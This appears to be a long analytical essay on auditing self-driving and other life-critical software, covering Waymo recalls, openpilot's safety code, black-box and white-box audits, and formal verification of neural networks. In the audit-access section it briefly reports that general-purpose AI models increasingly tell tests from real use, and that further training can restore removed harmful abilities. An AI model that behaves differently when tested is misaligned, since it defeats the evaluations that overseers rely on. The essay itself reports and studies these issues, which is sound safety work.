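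These counts lean towards bugs in readable code, partly because of how bugs are recorded. A developer who finds a mistake in a planner edits the code and records a bug fix. If a network misjudges a junction, the developer may collect more video and retrain it, and may never record a bug. Many recorded bugs are also harmless.

The tests in *DriveFuzz* (2022) avoid some of this bias because they start from bad driving. The testers ran driving software through varied traffic scenes in a simulator, looked for collisions and traffic violations, and replayed each failure to find its cause. They traced the failures to 34 bugs, including 17 previously unknown ones in Autoware. The bugs were spread across sensing, perception, planning and actuation, so dangerous behaviour came from both the written and the learned parts.

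Failures also spread between components. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robotics systems, which found that a failure often involved several components even when the fix changed only one file. In the Tempe crash, too, a perception error became lethal in the planner.

### Recalls of driverless taxis

Waymo, the Google sister company that operates thousands of driverless taxis, has filed several recalls since late 2025. Most were software updates or new limits on where the cars may drive.

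The first, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covered 3,067 cars. Some had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and then driven on too early. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature caused no such trouble until August 2025, when Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Afterwards the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the bus's way, and moved it. Waymo's fix was to prioritise waiting for a school bus over getting out of the way.

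Someone reading the code could have noticed earlier that this order of precedence was missing. But the old feature would have looked harmless in the version where it was harmless, which is a good reason to repeat an audit after every major update. The fix may not have been enough, either. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the regulator began examining the fix in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it.

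The next case is from April 2026, when an empty Waymo taxi detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping, so the fault lay in the car's response rather than its perception. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted the roads and weather in which its cars may drive, through weather controls and changes to its maps.

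Closed freeway lanes have been harder to deal with. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says cars drove into construction zones at speed because the software prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. On one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones. Waymo updated the software in June to improve recognition and change the priorities. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. The last three came after another update, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars.

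The other recall filed that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Recognising a gesture, or a row of cones in an unusual place, depends mostly on perception. The repeated failures on freeways suggest that perception is the harder half of the problem, and that someone reading the code can do little about it.

This sorting is partly guesswork, because Waymo left the space for the cause blank in its three filings from December 2025 to July 2026. When Waymo writes that its software "prioritized" one hazard over another, it could mean a ranking an engineer coded or a tendency a model learned in training. The public can't tell which, but someone with the source code could find out.

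### openpilot keeps its safety code small

comma.ai accepts that nobody can read openpilot's driving model and relies on a small amount of safety code that people can read. At its centre is a variable called "controls_allowed". As *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains, it turns on when the driver activates cruise control and off when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. The panda uses this variable to decide whether control commands may pass.

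The present design keeps this arrangement. According to comma.ai's current *Safety* page, anyone who changes the safety code must keep the full set of tests, add tests for whatever they changed, and pass them all. They also must not weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive steering and acceleration. The opendbc documentation mentions special modes, including one named "ALLOUTPUT", that comma.ai disables in the versions it releases. An auditor would want to confirm that they are disabled, and can do so by reading the code.

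An auditor can also work out what the limits permit. At openpilot's limit of one metre sideways in 0.9 seconds, a car with constant sideways acceleration would move almost five metres in two seconds, more than the width of a lane. The limit therefore protects a driver who reacts within about a second, but gives much less protection to one looking at a phone.

The panda can block a command, but it can't supply one that is missing. If the model failed to brake for a pedestrian, every message it sent could still be within the panda's limits. Uber's caps on braking were similar limits, and in Tempe they made the crash worse. comma.ai acknowledges this and tells drivers never to rely on the car to take or maintain an action. That condition is reasonable for driver assistance, but a driverless taxi has no driver to act instead.

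### Driving models that leave less to read

An end-to-end driving model computes a path or control commands from sensor data, without hand-written stages in between. If Uber's car had used one, no engineer would have written a rule that discarded past positions, or a list of goals that left out people crossing away from a crosswalk. The model might have had the same faults, but they would have been in its weights, where a reader could not find them. Supporters can fairly reply that Uber's written rules were a large part of the problem, and that a model trained on enough video of people crossing roads might never have acquired those faults.

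Self-driving companies are replacing hand-written code with neural networks. When Tesla released version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software in early 2024, it said that a single neural network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. In June 2025 it began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, using a later version of the software. comma.ai's removal of openpilot's hand-written planner and NVIDIA's release of Alpamayo 2 Super are part of the same trend.

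Some code remains even in these systems. kvynlim's March 2026 review of openpilot describes a control program that runs 100 times a second, with separate steering controllers for different types of car. Waymo's school-bus filing refers to a distinct method for predicting what others will do, so the company's software apparently still has stages that an auditor could examine one at a time. But an auditor of an end-to-end system would find far fewer decisions in the code than the NTSB found in Uber's.

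In a trial published in 2024, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia did the same with insulin dosing. The university's existing algorithm uses equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin to predict blood sugar under different possible doses, then chooses the best dose. An expert can follow each step. The researchers trained a neural network to reproduce the algorithm's doses. Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes spent 20 hours on each version, in random order, while staying at a hotel. Their blood sugar was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. Given identical inputs, the two differed by an average of 0.031 units of insulin per hour. The network needed about a sixth of the computation, which is useful in a small wearable device.

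Three hundred hours of use is too little to reveal a rare overdose, and a small average difference can hide an occasional large one. But an auditor of this network, unlike an auditor of a driving model, can compare it with an original algorithm that gives the intended dose for any input. The auditor can run both on millions of simulated cases and look for the largest disagreement. This works only if the network is meant to imitate written code. If developers trained a network on patients' data to outperform the old algorithm, a disagreement could be an error or an improvement, and the comparison alone would not show which.

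## Does an unreadable model defeat the argument for outside audit?

In July 2016, subscribers to an Australian mailing list were discussing whether a court might make Tesla open its source code to scrutiny. One of them, Jim Birch, doubted that anyone could understand it, because "a multilayer neural network is essentially a black box". Set out in full, the objection has two premises and a conclusion:

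1. An outside audit is worth having because a reader can trace the code to the system's behaviour.
2. In a system built around a learned model, the behaviour comes from weights, which nobody can trace in this way.
3. So opening the code of such a system gives the public little assurance.

In *Robot cars and the fear gap*, another subscriber, Clarke (2016), called this a poor reason to keep the code from independent auditors, but did not explain why.

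The second premise has expert support. In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described a new kind of software "written in neural network weights". *Data ex machina* (Boykis, 2017) quotes him as explaining that no human writes this software, because a typical network may have millions of weights. In MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, Karl Iagnemma, who founded the self-driving company nuTonomy, called the output of an end-to-end driving model "a fairly inscrutable function".

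### Four versions of the objection

Birch came close to the boldest conclusion, that an outside audit of such a system is worthless, but he allowed that somebody might assess the quality of the training, which would itself be an audit. If nobody can check a driving model, that is also at least as good a reason to keep it off the road as to stop asking for its code. *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) notes that critics of black-box software have argued from its opacity that nobody should use it in important contexts.

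A milder claim is that the drawbacks of these audits outweigh their benefits. Google's lobbying against access to source code leaned toward this view, as does *Whither Algorithmic Accountability*, from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. It quotes the investor Vijay Pande's remark that human intelligence has always been a black box too, and argues that AI is too beneficial to burden with transparency rules that nobody imposes on people.

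The comparison with people is weak for self-driving cars because one fault can affect a whole fleet. A careless driver endangers the people around one car, but Waymo had to recall 3,067 cars for a single fault in how they responded to school buses. The Niskanen Center also accepts that when a decision is important and the algorithm is complex, the law might have to require error analysis, measures of confidence, or proof that the system applies the same rules in every case. Someone outside the company would have to check that evidence.

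Other people worry about false comfort. Gary Marcus, for example, complains that open-weight models benefit from open source's good reputation. One reason for the worry, given in *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), is that a learning system's source code shows how it learns but not the rule it learned. A company could publish its training program, win praise for openness, and still leave everyone ignorant of how its cars respond to cyclists. An auditor can reduce this risk by stating which parts they examined and which they did not.

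Finally, some people want to extend the audit to the model. Bruce Schneier's claim that training data is a network's source code supports this. Karpathy had already described the dataset and the network's basic design as source code that training compiles into the finished program (quoted in Willison, 2022). According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), computer science researchers used to treat transparency as a property of the model, but some now also ask where the data came from, how developers framed the problem, and why they chose one model over another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* reports that debates about governments' use of AI have also become less focused on source code and data.

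People who take this last view can accept the entire second premise, and they call for more auditing. Their view fits the premises best, because a gap in an audit is normally a reason to fill it.

### Nobody could fully predict a program from its text

The first premise overstates what readers of ordinary code can do. Kroll and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars, list several reasons why reading code is a limited way to predict what it will do. A program's behavior may depend on the time of day or on what else is running on the computer. The same line can have a different meaning when the program uses another version of some shared software. The best commercial analysis tools missed the Heartbleed flaw, although they were designed to find that class of error. Programmers also hold a contest to write code that looks innocent to other programmers but does something malicious,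 such as miscounting votes.

Checking programs also has a mathematical limit. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will finish or run forever. A later theorem by H. G. Rice extends this to any non-trivial property of what programs do. To see why, suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would ever command full throttle. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, commands full throttle if the answer is "never", and does nothing if the answer is "at some point". Either answer would be wrong, so no perfect checker can exist.

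The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with the proof in mind. Kroll and colleagues therefore argue that designers should build systems to guarantee the properties that matter, because outsiders who analyse a finished program can rarely be certain that it has them.

The theorem is less of a problem for many neural networks than for ordinary code. A simple layered network performs the same fixed list of calculations for every input, so it always finishes. It is still hard to audit, because nobody can say what each calculation is for or try every possible image.

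Reading code is most useful when it guides testing. If a reader can see that a program treats every speed below 30 mph the same way, one test covers all of them. A model's weights show no such obvious groups, so an auditor has to run many more tests to learn as much. But even with Toyota's hand-written code, Barr's team had to disable tasks in real cars to learn what the failures it had found by reading would do on the road.

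*Accountable Algorithms* is less useful for judging whether disclosure does harm in life-critical systems, because its main examples are visas, loans and tax audits, where publishing the rules would help people cheat. A patient has nothing to gain from manipulating a pacemaker. An attacker might, but the maker can deal with that risk by restricting who reads the code.

### What an auditor can check without reading weights

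An auditor also needs to know whether the product is running the software that the maker disclosed. Kroll and colleagues point out that people can doubt this no matter how much the maker publishes. One remedy is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint, and with a good method, nobody knows a practical way to create a different file that matches. This works for weights as well as code, so an auditor can confirm that a car is running the model that passed the tests without understanding what the weights do.

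Ordinary code also determines what a system records and how long it keeps the records. From such records, the NTSB could reconstruct every label that Uber's software gave the woman in Tempe, even though nobody could have told from the model's weights why the labels changed. Kroll and colleagues warn that people can rewrite a log, like any other file, to show events that never happened. An auditor should therefore check who can alter the log and whether the system sends a copy to a separate, restricted computer.

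Before the NTSB published its report, the public knew little of this. At *Software Governance and Automobiles*, a 2018 Software Freedom Law Center panel, the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin complained that Uber had disclosed nothing about whether its sensors had detected the woman in time. Another panellist, Mike Milinkovich, thought companies would never give up such data voluntarily and that legislators would have to force them. A readable model would not have solved the problem at that point, because Uber was not disclosing the information.

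Reading code can also reveal what testing misses. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, so its cars ran cleanly in the laboratory and much less cleanly on the road. Testing inputs and outputs, which Google recommended over reading code, works badly when the software can detect the test. Outsiders did catch the problem by testing, but they had to measure the exhaust of cars driving on ordinary roads. Somebody with the code could have looked for the rule that distinguished a test from ordinary driving.

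### Kroll's argument that no system is wholly inscrutable

Joshua Kroll, lead author of *Accountable Algorithms*, took the argument further two years later in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, which calls it a category error to describe a computer system as impossible to understand. He argues that people who say this are looking only at the machinery, when they should look at the people who built the system, what they built it for, and why they thought it was good enough.

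Kroll proposes two ways to understand a system without following its calculations. He names them after the two ways logicians define a collection, by a rule for membership or a list of members.

Intensional understanding, which corresponds to the rule, comes from a system's purpose and design. A reviewer asks who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. Engineers of safety-critical systems often begin with invariants, properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control must always move the aircraft's control surfaces, so the engineers may fit several actuators in case one fails. A reviewer can judge that reasoning from documents, which for critical software may include a case the maker has written to convince a sceptical expert.

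Extensional understanding, which corresponds to the list, comes from measuring inputs, outputs and their consequences. This can reveal that the designers' assumptions were wrong from the start or have become outdated. But measurement alone can mislead. Kroll imagines a lending model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay. Even if the pattern is strong, a reviewer should reject the model, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Cruise's taxi may have made a similar error when it estimated where an articulated bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus.

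Kroll concludes that opacity is always a choice. The maker chooses whether to use a learned model, what to record about its development, and what to show to outsiders. If a company applies a learning method to data without considering what the result should capture, and harm follows, Kroll would call that malpractice.

His argument has several weak points, some of which he concedes. He admits that design records usually don't reach the people who need them for a review. He also says that measuring a system from outside can never guarantee a full account of its mechanism, and that in 2018 researchers were far from agreeing on how to test a learned model with access to its internals. The point about records strengthens the case for outside audit, because it means useful evidence exists and companies are withholding it.

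More seriously, Kroll infers too much from the maker's confidence. He argues that makers must have reasons for thinking their system fit for its purpose, so others can examine them. But those reasons may be poor. *Accountable Algorithms* describes the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that went into use on the basis of its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug then led to six accidents and three deaths. Investigators blamed the engineers' and operators' overconfidence both for the bug and for the failure to recognise it after several accidents. An auditor who had examined the manufacturer's reasons might have seen that they were weak, but would still not have known what the machine would do.

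Knowing a network's purpose is also of little help in predicting its rare failures. The documents may show that its designers meant it to detect pedestrians and trained it carefully on millions of images, but that cannot establish whether it will recognise a particular woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

Opacity is a choice only when a readable model would work about as well. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that an explainable model often performs almost as well as an opaque one. The University of Virginia's insulin trial supports this, since the neural network controlled blood sugar no better than the readable algorithm it imitated. But the paper draws partly on research into public policy, where models typically work with tables of facts about people. Nobody has written a readable program that recognises pedestrians in camera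 images nearly as well as a neural network. A carmaker can choose readable rules for planning and braking, as Uber did, but it has no comparable option for camera-based perception.

### Secrecy and complexity need different remedies

In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) identifies three causes of opacity: companies and states keep things secret, most people lack the technical skill to understand code, and machine-learning algorithms are hard to follow because of their scale and how they work. Each has a different remedy, as some of the cases already described show.

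| Cause of opacity | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Karen Sandler's defibrillator, whose makers refused to show her the code | A legal duty to let outsiders see it |
| Lack of skill | Jurors in the Bookout trial, who had to judge a dispute about memory use | Independent experts with enough time |
| Complexity | openpilot's driving model, whose weights anyone can download | Better tests, limits on the model's commands, or a simpler model |

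The objection to outside audit depends on treating secrecy and complexity as one problem. Publishing openpilot's weights did not make them readable, and publishing Waymo's would not either. But Waymo's source code would show whether an engineer or a model set the priorities mentioned in its recall reports, and the complexity of its models does not justify keeping that information secret.

Companies also have a motive to confuse the two. Cofone and Strandburg analyse this as a principal-agent problem, in which somebody acts on another's behalf but has different interests and knows more. They treat the makers and users of decision-making systems as agents of the public, and conclude that nobody should take a maker's claims about technical opacity at face value. The maker decides how opaque the system is, and can usually disclose something useful even about an unexplainable model, such as its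 objectives or the characteristics of its training data. Cooper and colleagues revive a related warning from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 that people would blame computers for harm or dismiss faults as unavoidable bugs, and that no human would answer for the result.

Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking for lopsided errors. If a system makes one kind of mistake much more often than another, they would presume that the maker must disclose more, unless it can justify itself. They are writing about decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, but the idea applies fairly well to cars. A driving system can annoy customers by braking for nothing or kill pedestrians by failing to brake when it should. Uber's one-second pause reduced false alarms but delayed braking. An auditor could use a lopsided record of that kind to decide where to look, even without being able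 to explain a single error.

### Bozhanov's proposal to open everything except the training

The software engineer Bozhidar Bozhanov suggested a compromise in *Self-Driving Cars Should Be Open Source*. Carmakers would publish all their code, but could keep secret how they trained their neural networks and what data they used, which he calls the "secret sauce". They could also keep their copyright, so the code need not be open source in the usual sense. Owners would compare software fingerprints to check that their cars were running the published code.

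Bozhanov's reasons are mostly about security. Hackers had shown that they could take control of a Jeep remotely through its entertainment system, which was connected to the network that operates the car's physical controls. He lists the beginner's mistakes that made this possible, including passwords written into the code and a command function that did not check who was using it. Another campaigner's post, *Untestable, unsafe and on the freeway*, argues on similar grounds that legislators should require carmakers to give their code to regulators and the public, just as they made seat belts compulsory.

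The objection about weights does not affect this part of the case, because every mistake on Bozhanov's list is in ordinary code. An attacker who can operate the brakes directly does not need to fool a neural network. Bozhanov goes too far in saying that open source has proved more resilient, since comparisons of open and closed software show no clear advantage for either, but anyone who looks for a hard-coded password can find it easily.

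The proposal is much weaker as a way to check how a car drives. Karpathy describes the data and the network's design as the real source code of a learned model, but Bozhanov exempts the data. An auditor could not find out whether the data included enough cyclists, or why the maker stopped training when it did.

Bozhanov also does not make clear whether "everything else" includes the model's weights. If it does, outsiders could run the model on a million recorded scenes, but competitors could too, and they would benefit from the secret training without paying for it. If it does not, owners could still check the fingerprint of the weights file but could test the model only by driving the car. Outside testers of openpilot, which is close to the first case, have learned a good deal about how it drives but much less about why it drives that way.

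The fingerprint check has practical problems too. Cars run compiled code, so an owner must be able to get exactly the same file by compiling the published code, which requires the maker to make its build process repeatable. The owner must also trust whatever reports the fingerprint. If the car's own computer reports it, an intruder who has replaced the software may have replaced the reporting program as well.

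### How much a readable guard is worth when the model is unreadable

Suppose that an accident requires two failures: the model computes a dangerous command, and a runtime guard fails to block it. Let m be the probability that the model makes such an error in an hour of driving, and let g be the probability that the guard misses it. If the two failures are independent, the risk of an accident in that hour is

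R = m × g.

If an audit leads the maker to improve the guard, so that g falls from g₁ to g₂, the risk falls by

m × (g₁ − g₂).

The same improvement is worth more when m is larger. The objection therefore supports outside audit, because distrust of the model is a reason to examine the guard more closely.

Suppose a fleet drives 3 million hours a year with a guard that misses one dangerous command in 100. Auditors read the guard's code and find a flaw, and the repaired guard misses one in 200.

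| Model errors | Dangerous commands a year | Accidents before the repair | Accidents after | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 300 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 in 100 hours | 30,000 | 300 | 150 | 150 |

The repair halves the number of accidents in every row, but it prevents 100 times as many with the worst model as with the best. The auditors also don't need to know which row applies, because halving g halves the risk even if nobody can determine m.

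### Where the multiplication fails

The formula assumes that the guard is no more likely to fail when the model does. Often the guard is more likely to fail then, because both depend on the same thing. If, in the middle row, 5% of the model's 3,000 errors happen when low sun blinds a camera that the guard also uses, the guard misses all 150 of them. It also misses one in 100 of the other 2,850, or about 28, so the fleet has about 178 accidents a year instead of 30. The repair prevents 14 of them, nearly as many as before, but 164 remain.

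The correct value of g is therefore the guard's failure rate when the model has gone wrong, which may be far higher than its average. If it is, an auditor who multiplies the average failure rates of the model and the guard will be much too optimistic. But reading the code and design documents is a good way to find the parts the two share, and it is how outsiders found that Toyota's fail-safes were inside Task X.

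The formula also fails when no guard covers the error. openpilot's panda does not receive the camera images, so low sun cannot affect it, but it can only block commands, not supply missing ones. If half of the 3,000 errors were missed braking, and no attentive driver stepped in, all 1,500 would lead to accidents. The guard would let through only 15 of the other 1,500. Repairing it would prevent seven or eight of the 1,515 accidents, so the auditors would do better to spend their time on the model. End-to-end driving makes uncovered errors more likely if a company removes its written checks along with its written planner.

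A stricter guard will also block some safe commands, which can be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag, for example, may cause a collision. The formula counts only the errors that a guard misses, so the strictest guard would always score best.

A guard that could brake when the driving system fails to would have to detect the pedestrian itself. At the 2018 panel, Gilpin described a similar arrangement in which one system would make the driving decisions and a second, which could explain its reasoning, would judge whether they made sense. She said the second system was still fairly slow. Most fast ways of recognising a pedestrian on camera use another learned model, so nobody could work out g by reading such a guard either. An auditor could still read the code that decides which system controls the brakes when the two disagree, and see whether somebody has switched one of them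 off, as happened in Uber's car.

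## What can an auditor learn about a model that nobody can read?

A guard that recognises pedestrians is usually a learned model itself, so an auditor eventually has to examine weights that nobody can read as rules. The auditor can still run the model, search for inputs that make it fail, look for familiar concepts in its internal numbers, and sometimes prove that a particular failure cannot happen. Which of these an auditor can do depends mainly on how much access they have. The table adapts one by Casper and colleagues for AI systems in general, and adds formal proofs.

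| Access | What the auditor can do | What this can establish | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test cases, search for failures by trial and error | That a failure exists, and roughly how common failures are on similar inputs | Whether untested inputs are safe |
| White-box | Search with the help of the weights, look for concepts inside the model, train it further, attempt proofs | More failures in less time, and for some properties, that no input in a defined range breaks them | Behaviour outside that range, and what most of the internal numbers mean |
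| Outside-the-box | Examine training data, code, documents and the maker's own tests | Why a fault arose and where to look for others | What the finished model does |

### What running the model can settle

If a model fails a black-box test, the auditor has solid evidence, because the test ran the actual model rather than relying on someone's description of it. A long run of passes is much weaker evidence. The number of possible colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits, so any practical set of tests covers a negligible share of them. The auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues warn that such guesses tend to miss unusual failures.

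Testing from outside also makes it hard to tell which part of a system failed. An auditor who could observe only the steering and braking of Uber's car in Tempe would have seen that it braked too late, but not that the system kept changing its label for the woman or that a written rule discarded her path each time. Some methods try to explain a model from outside by altering parts of the input and watching the output. According to Casper and colleagues, these explanations are often misleading because they fail to identify what caused the output.

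A maker who knows the tests can also adjust the outputs to pass them without fixing the fault, much as Volkswagen did with emissions. Some models now make this problem worse without the maker's help. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that general-purpose models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. That finding concerns systems such as chatbots, and a small driving network that computes only a curvature and an acceleration is less likely to make this distinction.

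### The least access an auditor needs, and the most

Casper and colleagues (2024) hold that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that black-box access is the minimum an auditor should have. They also say that it is not sufficient in every context, and cite Casper and colleagues in support.

Cen and Alur mainly argue against giving auditors substitutes for the finished model, such as the training data, the training procedure, or the model's structure without its weights. The same data or procedure can produce many different models, depending on details such as the random weights from which training starts, and these models may differ in accuracy and robustness. An auditor who has only these substitutes therefore has to run the finished model to learn how it behaves.

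They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. Black-box tests let the maker keep its secrets, and the auditor can repeat them after every update, even if the maker has redesigned the network. That is useful with a product like openpilot, whose maker keeps releasing new models.

The two papers differ on how much access beyond the minimum auditors should normally have. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, and that overly broad access can expose trade secrets or help attackers. They want auditors to define the question first and then work out what evidence would answer it. Casper and colleagues think white-box methods find so much more that a demanding audit should include them. They expect that makers can prevent leaks, for example by letting auditors run any analysis on the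 weights without copying them.

Some of this difference comes from the examples. Cen and Alur keep returning to a New York City law that requires independent audits of hiring software, to see whether it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups at different rates. An auditor can estimate a rate by running the software on enough applicants. Casper and colleagues are more concerned with a system's worst behaviour, and Cen and Alur's own mathematics shows why that is harder to audit. Let S be the set of situations in which people will use a system, ℓ(x) the harm its output does in situation x, and η the greatest harm allowed. The system complies if

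max ℓ(x) ≤ η, taken over every x in S.

An auditor who runs the model in a million situations learns the greatest harm it did in those million, but it may do greater harm in a situation the auditor didn't test. More passed tests can support the claim that failures are rare, but not the claim that there are none. In life-critical systems the worst case usually matters more than the average, so Casper and colleagues have the better argument there.

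Cen and Alur also point out that the auditor's starting assumption affects what a maker will reveal. If auditors presume that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, the maker does best by disclosing little, whereas a presumption of non-compliance gives the maker a reason to hand over whatever would convince them. The maker of a pacemaker knows far more about it than any auditor does, so presuming non-compliance seems the better rule for pacemakers.

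### Searching with the weights

With the weights, an auditor can calculate the gradient, which is how much a slight change in each input number would change the output. Calculating it for all the pixels of an image at once takes only a few times as much computation as running the model. The auditor then changes the image in the direction that makes the output worse, and repeats. Without the weights, the auditor could estimate the gradient by changing one number at a time, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and each would need its own run of the model.

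*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results that allow a rough comparison of testing with and without a network's weights. SobolBox treats the network as a black box, while SuperSimple uses the weights to run a basic gradient search. On aircraft networks with five inputs, 47 of the properties were false. SobolBox found an input that broke the property in 42 of those cases and SuperSimple in 38. On sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, 662 properties were false. SobolBox found such an input for 203 of them and SuperSimple for all 662. The tools differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that access to the weights helps much more as the number of inputs grows, and a camera image has thousands.

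Weights can also help an auditor determine whether a model that fails to stop at a red light detected the light, which Chen and colleagues could not establish for openpilot. The auditor can show the model many images of red and green lights, record its internal numbers, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the light's colour from those numbers alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present inside the model, though the model may not use it. If every probe fails, the model probably isn't responding to the colour of the light. Casper and colleagues make the same argument about whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics, and they caution that these methods are still imperfect.

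Auditors can also change the model's internal numbers directly, which sometimes exposes failures that are hard to trigger through the input. They can train the model further as well. In language models, training on a small number of new examples can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to remove. It is less clear what an auditor would look for by training a driving model further.

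### Proving something about every input in a range

If a search finds nothing, the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. Formal verification can give a stronger answer, because it works out what a network could compute for a whole range of inputs at once. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) describe a common method in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*. A program works through the network layer by layer and calculates, for each neuron (the network's basic unit), a range that is certain to contain every value the neuron could take. If the final range is within the permitted limits, the property being checked holds for every input in the starting range, including inputs nobody would have thought to test.

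A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how this works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose x₁ can be anything from 1 to 2, x₂ can be anything from 0 to 1, and y is a steering command that must stay below some limit. The simplest method keeps only a lowest and highest value for each neuron. Since x₁ + x₂ is between 1 and 3, so is h₁. Since x₁ − x₂ is between 0 and 2, so is h₂. The method then puts y between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3.

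But y can never reach 3. For h₁ to be 3, x₁ must be 2 and x₂ must be 1, and then h₂ is 1, not 0. The method has ignored the fact that both neurons depend on the same inputs. In this range x₁ is never smaller than x₂, so neither sum is ever negative and the max(0, …) never changes anything. That leaves

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂,

which is always between 0 and 2.

The calculated range of −1 to 3 is therefore sound but loose. It is sound because it contains every value y can take, so the method will never prove a limit that y can exceed. But the range is loose enough that the method can't prove some true limits. It can prove that y never exceeds 3, for example, but not that y never exceeds 2.5, although both are true. No sound method could prove a limit of 1.5, because x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 give y = 2.

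Dividing the inputs into smaller ranges can give a tighter result. If the program halves each input's range and repeats the calculation for all four combinations, the results together run from −0.5 to 2.5, which proves the limit of 2.5. The program can also record how each neuron depends on the inputs. If it stores h₁ as x₁ + x₂ instead of "between 1 and 3", the x₁ terms cancel and it gets the exact answer, 0 to 2. Singh and colleagues note that such methods take much more computation. The methods also become less exact when a neuron's sum could be either positive or negative. The program must then approximate or treat the two possibilities as separate cases, and n such neurons can create up to 2ⁿ cases.

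### From collision avoidance to camera images

Researchers have long used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to test these methods. A prototype had 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, such as turning left. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers could write down what the networks should do. For example, a network should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

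In a network of 300 neurons, each of which can be on or off, the number of possible cases has 91 digits. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that could still check networks of this size, about ten times as large as earlier tools could handle. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that the tool solves the network's sums first and considers whether individual neurons are on or off only when it has to, so it can often ignore many of the cases.

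Some of the original checks took days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47. A refutation also helps an auditor, because it includes a specific encounter between two aircraft that engineers can replay in a simulator.

The field has grown quickly. Eight teams took part in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main part of the competition. It proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million weights. That is 15 times as many weights as in the image-processing part of openpilot's model that Chen and colleagues studied.

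For networks of this kind, the main obstacle is now stating a property worth proving, rather than the network's size. Most of the image properties in the competition require that a single picture keep its label if no colour value changes by more than a small, set amount. An auditor who proves this for one photograph of a pedestrian learns nothing about the next pedestrian. The auditor would much rather prove that a car brakes for every pedestrian, but nobody can define which images contain a pedestrian in terms of limits on pixel values, which is largely why the car needs a learned model.

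One of the competition's problems gets around this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The tools then analyse both networks together, so the result covers every image that the second network can generate. Several tools completed all 60 checks of whether the steering stayed close to that of a simpler formula. But the result doesn't cover camera images that the second network can't generate, which could include images of snow.

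Small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, the winning verifier found violations in 36 of 45 checks and could not prove that there were none in the other nine. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes the networks less accurate. One such network sorted small pictures into ten categories and was right 84% of the time. For 66% of the pictures, a verifier could prove that it stayed right if each colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. Training for changes of up to 8 steps reduced those figures to 57% and 35%.

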